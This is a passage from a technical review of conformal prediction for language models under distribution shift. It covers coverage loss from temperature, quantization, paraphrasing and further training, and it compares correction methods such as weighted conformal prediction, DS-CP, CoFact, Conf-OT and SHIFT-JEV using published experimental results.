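Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision, mostly to save memory. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding shifts the logits in ways that are hard to predict. If it lowered B's logit from 2.0 to 1.5, B's probability would fall from 0.21 to 0.14, and B would again drop out of the prediction set. Unlike temperature, quantization can also change how the options rank.

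An operator who can read the logits can avoid the temperature problem by always computing scores at one temperature, whatever temperature the model uses to generate text. This doesn't work for scores based on how often an answer appears among samples. In the example, 20 samples would miss B about 1% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 13% of the time at 0.5. For open-ended questions, a lower temperature can therefore also reduce the maximum achievable coverage.

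### Calibrating in one setting and deploying in another

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measures the loss of coverage on eight open-weight models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and DeepSeek families. It combines three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and a 4-bit format) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), for twelve settings. It calibrates LAC at α = 0.1 in each setting, on 2,500 to 8,000 questions per dataset, and averages the results over three random splits.

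The datasets were MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (five options), DBPedia-14 (short texts to sort into 14 topics) and MobileActions (requests to match with a phone function). With deployment at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, average coverage over the eight models was:

| Dataset | Calibrated in the same setting | Average of the other 11 settings | Worst of the other 11 |
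|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Average coverage with mismatched calibration was below the target for every model on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. On DBPedia-14, average coverage ranged from 79.5% to 94.6%, depending on the model.

With mismatched calibration, APS lost as much coverage on CommonsenseQA as LAC did. Its coverage still averaged about 89% because it had started higher, at 98%, with sets that averaged 3.7 of the five options, compared with 2.0 for LAC.

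### Why the direction of the error varies

Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory of when changing a setting raises or lowers coverage. The model's accuracy probably explains much of the pattern. Lowering the temperature takes probability away from every option except the top few. Small models often fail to rank the correct answer to an MMLU-Pro question first, so a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature excludes many correct answers.

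The effect reverses when the top option is nearly always correct. Qwen2.5-7B is highly accurate on DBPedia-14, and thresholds from other settings gave it 94.6% coverage at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage fell at higher temperatures, because a threshold calibrated at 0.5, where the top label has a probability near one, is so strict that even a correct top label fails it at a temperature of 2.

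For this model, coverage under the worst mismatched calibration averaged only 22.0% across the four deployment temperatures. It was 88.1% at a temperature of 0.5, so it must have been close to zero at the other three. The set sizes also imply that nearly all the sets at those three temperatures were empty. An operator would notice empty sets, but would have no sign of the failure on MMLU-Pro, where the sets are small and plausible.

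### Temperature or precision

When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the deployment temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three precisions, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 64.8%, almost the same as before. When they kept deployment at 4 bits and averaged over the four temperatures, mismatched coverage was 84.2%, and worst-case coverage averaged 71.9%. In both experiments, worst-case coverage was below target for every model on every dataset, except for Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14 in the first experiment, where it was 90.3%. They conclude that a mismatch in either temperature or precision is enough to push coverage below target.

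The evidence is stronger for temperature than for precision. Neither experiment isolates one factor, because the calibration settings varied in both. Temperature alone must change the scores, as the arithmetic above shows, but the evidence for precision is indirect. With Gemma-2-2B on MMLU-Pro, at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, the highest of the twelve thresholds gave 93.5% coverage, compared with 89.9% for the matching one. The highest threshold almost certainly came from another precision at the same temperature, because higher temperatures gave much lower thresholds on this dataset. Precision alone therefore seems to change coverage for some models, but by a few percentage points rather than thirty.

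### Safeguards when the setting is unknown

Pooling the calibration scores from all twelve settings gives 90% coverage on average if the settings occur equally often in use, but it does not guarantee 90% for any one of them. On MMLU-Pro at 4 bits, coverage with pooled calibration averaged about 90% over the four temperatures but was only 68.6% at a temperature of 0.5.

A stricter option is to compute a threshold for each setting and always use the largest. The prediction set then includes everything that the threshold for the true setting would include, so coverage is at least 1−α in every setting tested. This guarantee does not extend to settings that the operator left out.

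Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the setting from the model's output:

1. Use half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each setting at α = 0.05.
2. Apply all twelve thresholds to the output for a new question and record the twelve set sizes.
3. Give these sizes to a small classifier, calibrated on the other half of the data, which returns a list of plausible settings. The list includes the true one at least 95% of the time.
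4. Use the largest threshold among the plausible settings.

The two 5% errors add up to at most 10%, so coverage is at least 90% on average over the mix of settings in the calibration data. Using the largest threshold instead maintains coverage in each setting separately.

Both safeguards restored coverage in nearly all cases, at a high price. These are average set sizes over the eight models, with deployment at 4 bits and averaged over the four temperatures:

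| Dataset | Matching threshold | Largest threshold | Inferred settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBPedia-14 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Both safeguards returned nearly all the options for MMLU-Pro questions, which have about 9.5 on average. The matching sets were hardly useful either, which is due more to small models struggling with hard questions than to the safeguards.

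Inferring the setting helps only if the output reveals which one was used. With Qwen2.5-7B on MobileActions, an average of 11.8 of the 12 settings remained plausible, probably because most prediction sets contain one option whatever the threshold. The lower thresholds made up for the stricter error level on DBPedia-14, but not on MMLU-Pro or CommonsenseQA.

An operator who controls the system needs neither safeguard, because logging the setting and keeping a separate threshold for each one is enough. The safeguards are meant for users whose provider changes settings without telling them. However, these users would need calibration outputs from every setting the provider might use, and they may have no way to get them.

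### After further training

Further training changes a model's weights and can make it better on one subject and worse on another, so the scores may move in different directions. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) studies models trained on one subject after another, which tend to forget the earlier ones. The models must then answer questions from an unknown mix of subjects.

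The method first estimates the mix of subjects in the new questions. A program assigns each question to the subject whose calibration questions it most resembles, and the method corrects the counts for the program's known error rates. For example, suppose the program labels 90% of science questions and 20% of history questions as science. If it labels 620 of 1,000 new questions as science, the true number s satisfies 0.9s + 0.2(1,000 − s) = 620, so s = 600. The method then adjusts the calibration data to the same mix of 60% science and 40% history.

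The method also lets the model decline a question when its sampled answers vary widely, either by refusing to answer or by adding a "can't answer" label to the set. It calibrates its cut-offs on answerable and unanswerable questions. It picks the combination of error levels that gives the smallest sets among those that should meet the overall target.

Zhou and Cheng tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MMLU. They divided each dataset into three to five subjects and used 1,000 calibration questions per subject. In most tests, 3,000 questions came from one subject and 200 to 500 from each of the others.

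On TriviaQA, the unadjusted threshold gave too much coverage when most questions were about geography and too little when most were about entertainment. Adjusting the threshold for the mix of subjects brought coverage close to the target. The estimated number of questions in the dominant subject was off by 1% to 2%. At α = 0.1, Llama's sets averaged 2.5 answers when geography dominated and 3.7 when entertainment did, while Gemma's averaged 2.7 and 11.1. Zhou and Cheng suggest that geography was easier because the models had trained on it last.

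Zhou and Cheng always calibrated the model they tested, so their experiment does not show how much coverage an operator would lose by keeping a threshold from before the training. They say the model must answer the calibration questions again after every training stage. Reweighting the old scores cannot replace this step, since the questions are the same and only the model has changed. With 5,000 calibration questions and 20 samples each, every stage would require 100,000 new answers. Skipping the step is risky, because in the claim-filtering experiments described earlier, results often missed the target when thresholds calibrated on GPT-4's claims were applied to other models.

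### When only the wording changes

A model may give different answer probabilities for two questions that mean the same thing, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city serves as France's capital?" In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM reword multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. They compared results with all questions in their original wording, with all questions reworded, and with only the test questions reworded. They used 10,000 questions from each benchmark, 30% of them for calibration and 30% for testing. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above".

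For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, LAC's coverage fell from 89.0% with the original wording to 86.5% when only the test questions were reworded. With about 3,000 test questions, this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Rewording the calibration questions too brought coverage back to 88.9%, but the average set grew from 2.63 options to 2.95.

Average coverage can also hold while individual sets change. For Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks, Xin and colleagues counted the options that entered or left the set when a question was reworded:

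| Score | Coverage on reworded questions | Average set size | Options changed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Own probabilities, averaged over six wordings | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Small trained network, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Same network, averaged over six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The first row meets the 90% target, yet up to 36% of questions got a different set after rewording. This is consistent with the marginal guarantee, which concerns only the share of sets that contain the correct answer. A system that answers only when the set holds one option may therefore answer one patient's question automatically but send another patient's equivalent question to a doctor. A user could also reword a question until the set shrinks to one option, and the guarantee would not cover a wording chosen this way.

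The small network in the last two rows predicts the answer from the model's internal state. Most of the improvement comes from training it on labelled questions, which raised accuracy on the reworded questions from 66% to 80%. Averaging over six wordings reduced the number of changed options by a further 16%. Averaging the model's own probabilities made the sets less stable, so paraphrasing alone does not solve the problem.

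If only the new questions are reworded, the coverage guarantee for the averaged scores also requires that rewording an already reworded question produce the same distribution of wordings as rewording the original. A paraphrasing program is unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly, and people who phrase their own questions may depart from it further. Xin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss of coverage when the condition holds only approximately.

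The numerical form of the score may also affect set size. With rewording throughout, LAC's sets for Qwen3-8B on MMLU averaged 5.62 options, while sets from a score based on the logarithm of the same probabilities averaged 2.58. Both scores rank the options in the same order, so their sets should be almost identical. Rounding is a likely cause. If the computer stores one minus a tiny probability as exactly one, many options tie at the threshold.

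### What an evaluation must record

A coverage figure applies to the system that produced it. To judge whether it applies to their own system, a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact model version, including any training since calibration
- the precision of the weights and of the stored scores
- the temperature used for scoring, the temperature used for sampling, and the number of samples
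- the full prompt, and whether a person or a program worded the questions
- the score, the threshold and the origin of the calibration questions

Doula and Mühlhäuser add that an evaluation should state whether the deployment setting is known, varies in a stable mix or is hidden, because each case needs a different guarantee. They also recommend reporting coverage for the mismatches between calibration and deployment settings that could occur in practice, alongside the usual coverage for matching settings.

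If the questions list their answer options, an operator can check for unannounced changes to the system without collecting new labels. They can keep a few hundred labelled questions apart from the calibration set, run them through the system every week and count how many correct answers still score below the threshold. Because the questions stay the same, even a modest drop in that count suggests that the system has changed.

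## Restoring coverage after a shift

The most reliable way to restore coverage is to label a few hundred cases from the new domain and compute a new threshold. Other methods are meant to avoid this labelling. Some need only unlabelled questions or images from the new domain, some need feedback after each prediction on whether it was right, and a few use no new data and withhold the riskiest answers. All of them replace the missing labels with an assumption that the user can rarely check.

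### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration case by its density ratio. This ratio is how common such cases are in the new domain divided by how common they are in the old one. In the earlier hospital example, infants fall from half of the scans to 5%, so each infant scan gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and every other scan gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

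Suppose that four calibration cases score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with α = 0.4. Without weights, k = ⌈5 × 0.6⌉ = 3, so the threshold is 0.6. Now give the last case a weight of 4, and the other three and the new question a weight of 1 each. The new question's score is still unknown, so its share of the weight counts as infinitely high:

| Score | Weight | Share of the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
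| 0.2 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50% | 87.5% |
| ∞ (new question) | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |

The running total first reaches 60% at 0.8, which becomes the threshold.

Without a shift, the proof uses the fact that each of the n+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance that a particular case is the new one is its share of the total weight, as shown in the table. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so coverage is again at least 1−α.

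This guarantee requires the true density ratios and an unchanged relation between inputs and correct answers. The old domain must also contain every kind of case found in the new one. If the calibration set came from a hospital that treats no infants, no choice of weights could make it represent a hospital that does.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the four calibration cases above, it is 49/19, or about 2.6 equally weighted cases.

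### Why density ratios are hard to estimate for text

Researchers usually estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% probability of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If it is trained on twice as many old inputs as new ones, the same probability gives a weight of 8.

Reweighting the calibration data can work well for a handful of measurements, such as age and blood pressure. A prompt has so many features that a classifier can often separate two domains almost perfectly, which makes the weights extreme. Suppose the classifier assigns 99% probability to the correct one of two exam subjects for every question. Each of 1,000 calibration questions then gets a weight of 1/99, for a total of about 10, while a new question gets 99. The calibration scores hold only 9% of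 the weight, so the threshold is infinite and every answer enters the set. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that weights estimated from raw prompts are unreliable and prone to this kind of collapse.

### Weights that do not have to be right

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped the requirement for correct ratios. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight than old ones. The new question has a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

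1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data changes if case i and the new case swap places. This measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Under exchangeability a swap changes nothing, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

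Suppose dᵢ is 0.02 for 100 recent calibration cases and 0.3 for 900 old ones. With equal weights of 1, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 27 percentage points. Reducing each old case's weight to 0.1 lowers this to 15 points. Leaving the old cases out lowers it to 2 points, but the threshold then depends on only 100 cases.

The bound applies to any kind of shift, including one in which the correct answers change. But nobody can calculate dᵢ without labelled cases from the new domain, so the bound explains why similar cases should get more weight but cannot be used to predict coverage.

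### DS-CP: one threshold for a new domain

Lin and colleagues' method, DS-CP, estimates density ratios from a compressed version of each prompt:

1. Convert the calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled questions from the new domain into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart, and convert its probabilities into weights for the calibration questions.
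3. Instead of the new question's own weight, use λ, the largest weight of any calibration question.
4. Compute the weighted threshold and use it for the whole batch.

The third step caps the influence of an extreme question. If the calibration weights are 1, 1, 1 and 4 and a new question has a weight of 5, the calibration scores have 7/12, or 58%, of the total weight. At α = 0.4 they need at least 60%, so the threshold would be infinite. DS-CP uses λ = 4 in place of the 5, which raises the calibration scores' share to 7/11, or 64%, and keeps the threshold at 0.8.

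This makes the sets usable, but less cautious for the questions to which the calibration data are least relevant. If the ratios are correct and a question's own weight is below λ, the DS-CP set is at least as large as the set from ordinary weighting. The set may be too small when the weight is above λ.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound like that of Barber and colleagues for weights that depend on the prompts. The possible loss of coverage is small if the heavily weighted calibration questions have nearly the same score distribution as the new question. This is plausible when scores change gradually between neighbouring embeddings. The user can't compute the loss, so DS-CP does not guarantee 90% coverage in any particular new domain.

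The effective sample size, n_eff, determines how conservative the method is. The share of weight placed at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). At α = 0.1, the threshold is therefore always infinite if n_eff is below 9 and always finite if it is at least 81. Lin and colleagues give no effective sample sizes for their experiments, so it is unclear how much usable data remained after weighting.

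### What DS-CP achieved on 272 subject pairs

The experiments covered 16 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Qwen and Yi. They used a version of MMLU with 10,000 six-option questions in 17 subjects. Calibrating on each subject and testing on each of the others gave 17 × 16 = 272 subject pairs, a much broader test than Kumar and colleagues ran. The main tests used LAC at α = 0.1.

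With the ordinary threshold, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models had a median below 90%. DS-CP raised the median for all 16 models and left far fewer pairs with very low coverage. It also made the sets larger. Lin and colleagues call the increase modest, but they plot coverage and set size without giving averages, so the trade-off is hard to judge precisely. Results were similar with APS, with two other embedding models, and with two other classifiers.

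A median coverage slightly below 90% isn't alarming, because nearly half of the pairs would fall below the target by chance even without a shift. The pairs with very low coverage are stronger evidence of harm, and DS-CP's effect on them is its most useful result.

Lin and colleagues also ask whether the method adapts to the shift or merely enlarges every set. Coverage improved most where ordinary coverage was lowest and changed little where it was already sufficient. They take this as evidence of adaptation, but raising the threshold equally for every input could produce the same pattern. If doing so recovered a third of all missed answers, coverage of 70% would rise to 80%, while coverage of 96% would rise only to about 97%. A better test would compare DS-CP with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter α, chosen to give the same average set size.

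Part of the gain comes from added caution. As Lin and colleagues raised λ from zero to five times the largest weight, coverage rose or stayed level and the sets grew. Coverage could miss the target on strongly shifted pairs when λ was below the largest weight, and raising λ well above that weight enlarged the sets quickly for little extra coverage.

According to the paper, the method depends on the embeddings and the classifier, needs enough unlabelled prompts from the new domain, and has been tested only on multiple-choice questions. The main comparison was with ordinary conformal prediction, not with other corrections for shift. The paper also warns that a larger set under severe shift does not mean the model has become more reliable.

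An embedding that captures a question's topic may also miss its difficulty. If a clinic starts to receive harder questions about the same diseases, the prompts may look almost unchanged and get nearly equal weights. The same happens when a new guideline changes the correct answer to an old question. DS-CP would then use almost the ordinary threshold, and coverage could fall without warning.

### Weights from nearest neighbours

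Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, weight the calibration tokens separately for each prediction. As the model generates text, their method finds the calibration tokens whose internal representations are closest to the current one and gives closer neighbours more weight when setting the threshold for the next token.

This method needs no batch from the new domain, and its threshold can change from one token to the next. DS-CP instead gives every question in a batch the same threshold, even if only half resemble the calibration data. However, the neighbour weights depend on a chosen measure of similarity, and Lin and colleagues point out that these weights have no coverage guarantee of their own. The bound for fixed weights does not directly apply because these weights depend on the input.

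An input far from all the calibration data causes the same problem. With a weight of 1 for the new token and α = 0.1, the neighbours' weights must add up to at least 9 for a finite threshold. Fifty distant neighbours with a weight of 0.1 each add up to only 5, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains the whole vocabulary. Rescaling those weights upwards would give a finite threshold, but it would be based on tokens that have little to do with the current one.

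### Realigning the scores of CLIP

Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, change the scores and leave the calibration cases equally weighted. Their method, Conf-OT, works on a whole batch of images with CLIP:

1. Put CLIP's scores for all calibration and test images in one table, with a row for each label and a column for each image, and convert them to positive numbers.
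2. Rescale the rows so that each label's share of the total matches its frequency in the calibration set.
3. Rescale the columns so that every image has the same total, then repeat both rescalings twice more.
4. Turn each column into probabilities and run split conformal prediction as usual.

The "OT" stands for optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another at the lowest cost. If CLIP predicts "dog" far too often in a collection that is half cats, rescaling might multiply the "cat" row by 1.5 relative to the "dog" row. An image scored 55% "dog" and 45% "cat" would then be scored 45% "dog" and 55% "cat".

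Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues averaged results over 15 image datasets, using half of each test set for calibration and 20 random splits. For one mid-sized version of CLIP at α = 0.1, coverage was about 90% with and without Conf-OT. These were the other results:

| Score | Average set size: before | After | Average gap per class: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 5.52 | 4.40 | 10.4 points | 9.5 points |
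| APS | 9.87 | 7.64 | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |
| RAPS | 8.12 | 6.68 | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |

The gap per class is the distance between a class's coverage and the target. Accuracy also rose, from 63.8% to 66.7%. The procedure added about a second for 50,000 ImageNet images on ordinary processors.

The calibration and test images came from the same dataset, with no shift between them, so these results do not show that Conf-OT restores lost coverage. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues address the shift between CLIP's training images and the task images, which makes sets large without affecting their coverage. The evidence on restoring coverage comes from Sharma and Dutta's sketches, where Conf-OT brought average coverage close to 90% but left coverage for the worst class at or near zero.

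Another weakness of Conf-OT is that it takes label frequencies from the calibration labels alone. It therefore treats calibration and test images slightly differently, so the exact coverage guarantee doesn't strictly follow. The effect on coverage seems negligible in these experiments, but it could be much larger if the mix of labels changed, because the method would push the new predictions towards the old frequencies. Assuming equal frequencies for all labels avoids this difference in treatment, but LAC's sets then shrink only from 5.52 to 5.32 labels on average.

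### When the correct answer arrives later

Some systems soon learn whether they were right. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, for instance, gets its answer tomorrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the error level after each prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here α is the target, α(t) is the level used at step t, and error(t) is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The step size, γ, controls how fast the level adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

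Summing the updates over T steps shows that the average error differs from α by the total change in the working level, divided by γT. If the level falls below zero, the sets include every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above one, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. The level therefore stays close to the range from zero to one, and the gap between the average error and α shrinks as T grows, whatever the shift.

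The gap can take a long time to close. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound allows a gap of 9 percentage points after 2,000 steps and 0.9 points after 20,000. The bound also applies only to the average over time and doesn't guarantee that the sets are useful.

Most LLM systems never receive feedback on whether an answer was correct. If a hospital had experts check every medical answer to provide that feedback, it would hardly need the prediction sets. An operator could instead have experts check a random sample and update only on those cases, but the system would adapt more slowly.

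### CoFact: following a stream without labels

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with claim filtering for prompts that arrive one at a time. After each prompt and answer, the method updates its estimate of the density ratios, reweights the old calibration answers and computes a new threshold for removing claims. It needs no labels after the initial calibration.

One estimator cannot suit both slow and sudden changes, so CoFact runs several at once, about a dozen for a run of 2,000 steps. The first restarts at every step, the second every two steps, the third every four, and so on. Estimators that restart often react quickly, while the others draw on more data. CoFact combines them, giving more weight to those that have recently distinguished new prompts and answers well from the calibration data. It can measure this without knowing which claims are true.

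The theory requires three main conditions:

- The truth of a claim depends on the prompt and answer in the same way throughout.
- The density ratios have an upper limit and follow a simple exponential formula.
- The estimated weights do not all shrink to nearly zero.

With high probability, the gap between the average error over T steps and α is then at most of the order of

max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

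ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. V adds up how much the distribution changes from each step to the next. One of the lemmas in the appendix bounds the average error of the estimated ratios using the slower rate (V/T)^(1/3), so the more cautious reading is that the gap may shrink at that rate.

At either rate, the gap vanishes only if the average change per step, V/T, becomes small. If a stream keeps changing by the same amount at every step, V/T stays constant and more data do not close the gap. The formula also leaves its constants unspecified, so an operator cannot use it to calculate a figure such as "within two points after 1,000 prompts".

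### How CoFact performed

Hu and colleagues tested the method on medical answers (MedLFQA) and biographies (WikiData), both written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They simulated shifts over 2,000 steps. The medical stream moved towards longer answers, and the biographies towards people whose Wikipedia pages get few views. With a gradual shift and a 90% target, the results were:

| Data | Method | Answers with no false claim | Claims kept |
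|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | One fixed threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% |
| MedLFQA | Thresholds by group (Cherian and colleagues) | 94.0% | 38.9% |
| MedLFQA | Ordinary weighting, all test prompts known | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| MedLFQA | CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% |
| WikiData | One fixed threshold | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| WikiData | Thresholds by group (Cherian and colleagues) | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| WikiData | Ordinary weighting, all test prompts known | 89.5% | 76.8% |
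| WikiData | CoFact | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact gave almost the same results when the shift came in waves or sudden jumps. On MedLFQA, its coverage had a standard deviation of about two points between runs, so a single stream could miss the target by more than these averages do.

The gain on WikiData is small because the fixed threshold lost less than two points of coverage there. Ordinary weighting did just as well and kept slightly more claims, but it used all the test prompts in advance, which is unrealistic.

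CoFact's lead on MedLFQA is harder to explain. It persisted in a test where the shift stayed constant, even though tracking changes over time offers no advantage there and ordinary weighting had more information. In that test, 90.4% of CoFact's answers were free of false claims, compared with 85.9% for ordinary weighting, but CoFact kept only 71% of the claims, compared with 86%. Some of its lead may therefore come from a stricter threshold, and here too a comparison with a stricter α would help.

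The poor result for thresholds by group on WikiData is also surprising, because popularity shifts in this test and Cherian and colleagues' method handled differences in popularity well in their own experiment with biographies. The way Hu and colleagues set up the comparison may explain it.

They also compared CoFact with adaptive conformal inference, which received the true labels. With γ = 0.001, about 91% of the medical answers had no false claim and about 63% of the claims remained. With γ = 0.01, the figures were about 99% and 13%. The second result conflicts with the published update rule. With so few errors, 2,000 updates would have raised the working level by about 1.7, well past the point at which the filter keeps every claim. The version tested probably differed from the published rule, so these figures are weak evidence of how well adaptive conformal inference works.

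WildChat+ is the most realistic of the three tests. Hu and colleagues took 1,450 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and that Wikipedia could help answer. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half, during which the mix of topics changed. Both earlier methods stayed below the 90% target most of the time. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 steps but came close to the target after about 150. Each point on the curves averages roughly 100 answers, so chance alone produces a standard deviation of three percentage points per run.

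A system that needs 150 prompts to adapt leaves its first users less protected, and users may move on from a new topic before the estimates adjust. CoFact also cannot detect changes in the facts. If a country elects a new president, last year's answer about its leader becomes false, although the prompt and the answer are unchanged.

### Setting unfamiliar questions aside

A system can also refuse to answer questions that do not fit the calibration data. *SConU* (2025), short for selective conformal uncertainty, tests whether the model's uncertainty on each new question is consistent with its uncertainty on the calibration questions, and rejects the question if it is not.

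Such a test can use the same rank argument as conformal prediction. If k of the n calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, the p-value is (k+1)/(n+1). For example, if 20 of 999 calibration questions are at least as uncertain, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 2.1%. This is below a cut-off of 5%, so the system sets the question aside. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the system sets it aside at most 5% of the time.

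For those familiar questions, the guarantee is slightly weaker. At most 10% of them are both accepted and missed, so if the system accepts 95% of them, the miss rate among accepted questions is at most 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%. Unfamiliar questions that pass the test have no such guarantee, because a high p-value means only that the model's uncertainty is not unusual, which can also be true when the model is confidently wrong.

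In the earlier example of 1,000 new questions, coverage is 90% on the 700 familiar questions and 50% on the 300 unfamiliar ones. If the test sets aside 5% of the familiar questions and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, without changing coverage within either group, the system accepts 665 familiar and 120 unfamiliar questions. Coverage is 84% on the accepted questions, up from 78% on all 1,000 but still short of 90%.

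People with unfamiliar questions benefit much less from this. Most receive no answer, and the rest receive prediction sets that omit the correct answer half the time. If the unfamiliar questions come mainly from one hospital or one group of patients, that group faces most of the delays and more of the errors. An operator should therefore report how many questions the test sets aside in each group, and measure coverage on a labelled sample of those it accepts.

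### Whether internal layers give better warning

A model's internal layers hold more information than its final probabilities, so researchers have tried to use those layers to build more dependable scores. But there is no general reason to expect such scores to keep their coverage after a shift.

The 2026 experiments with CONFIDE and with Xin and colleagues' small trained network do not settle this. CONFIDE's coverage was poor for some labels even without a deliberate shift, and Xin and colleagues changed the wording of the questions but not their subject.

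*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested an internal-layer signal on several new domains. The signal was the distance from an input to the nearest familiar examples, based on the final layer's internal values averaged over the input text. It was close to useless for ranking answers by their risk of being wrong. A wrong answer had a greater distance than a correct one 54% of the time with Qwen3-0.6B and 50% of the time with Qwen3-4B, where 50% is chance. Adding the distance to a score based on the model's probabilities also led to more breaches of the error limits.

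How familiar an input looks does not always match how hard it is. The distance was much better at detecting that a whole stream had moved to a new domain, usually within about a dozen inputs. Internal layers may still provide better scores than this simple average, but showing that they withstand a shift requires tests on new domains with labelled answers.

### SHIFT-JEV: limiting errors among the answers given

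SHIFT-JEV, an October 2026 preprint, aims to keep the error rate among answered questions below a limit by abstaining more often, rather than to restore coverage. The tests used models that choose from a list of options, mainly fine-tuned versions of the small open-weight Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

The method predicts the risk of each answer from signals such as the top probability, its lead over the second option and the number of options. It then certifies a cut-off on labelled data, much as COIN does, so that the error rate for familiar data stays below the limit with 90% probability. The labelled data include two deliberately different datasets that represent future shifts. The method applies a stricter cut-off, if one is available, to inputs that look unfamiliar and to all inputs after a drift alarm.

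Saeed and colleagues compared several rules on nine shifted datasets with three random seeds, or 27 tests per model. These are the results for a 10% error limit:

| Rule | Model | Answered | Wrong, of answers given | Tests above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC sets with one option | 0.6B | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 |
| Top probability, certified cut-off | 0.6B | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified cut-off | 0.6B | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
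| Full SHIFT-JEV | 0.6B | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 |
| LAC sets with one option | 4B | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Top probability, certified cut-off | 4B | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified cut-off | 4B | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4B | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

The learned score clearly helped, especially with the smaller model. The rest of SHIFT-JEV added little, and with the larger model the simpler learned score exceeded the limit less often. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that sending unfamiliar inputs to a separate cut-off had almost no effect. Applying the stricter cut-off to every input reduced the breaches to three and two, but also reduced the number of answers. They found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs a fresh test. The rule resembles using the largest threshold when a model's settings are unknown.

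At a 5% limit, SHIFT-JEV had no breaches, but the smaller model answered none of the shifted questions and the larger one answered only 1.4%. The learned score is also not better for every model. With Phi-4-mini, which Saeed and colleagues did not fine-tune, the top probability alone caused no breaches at a 10% limit.

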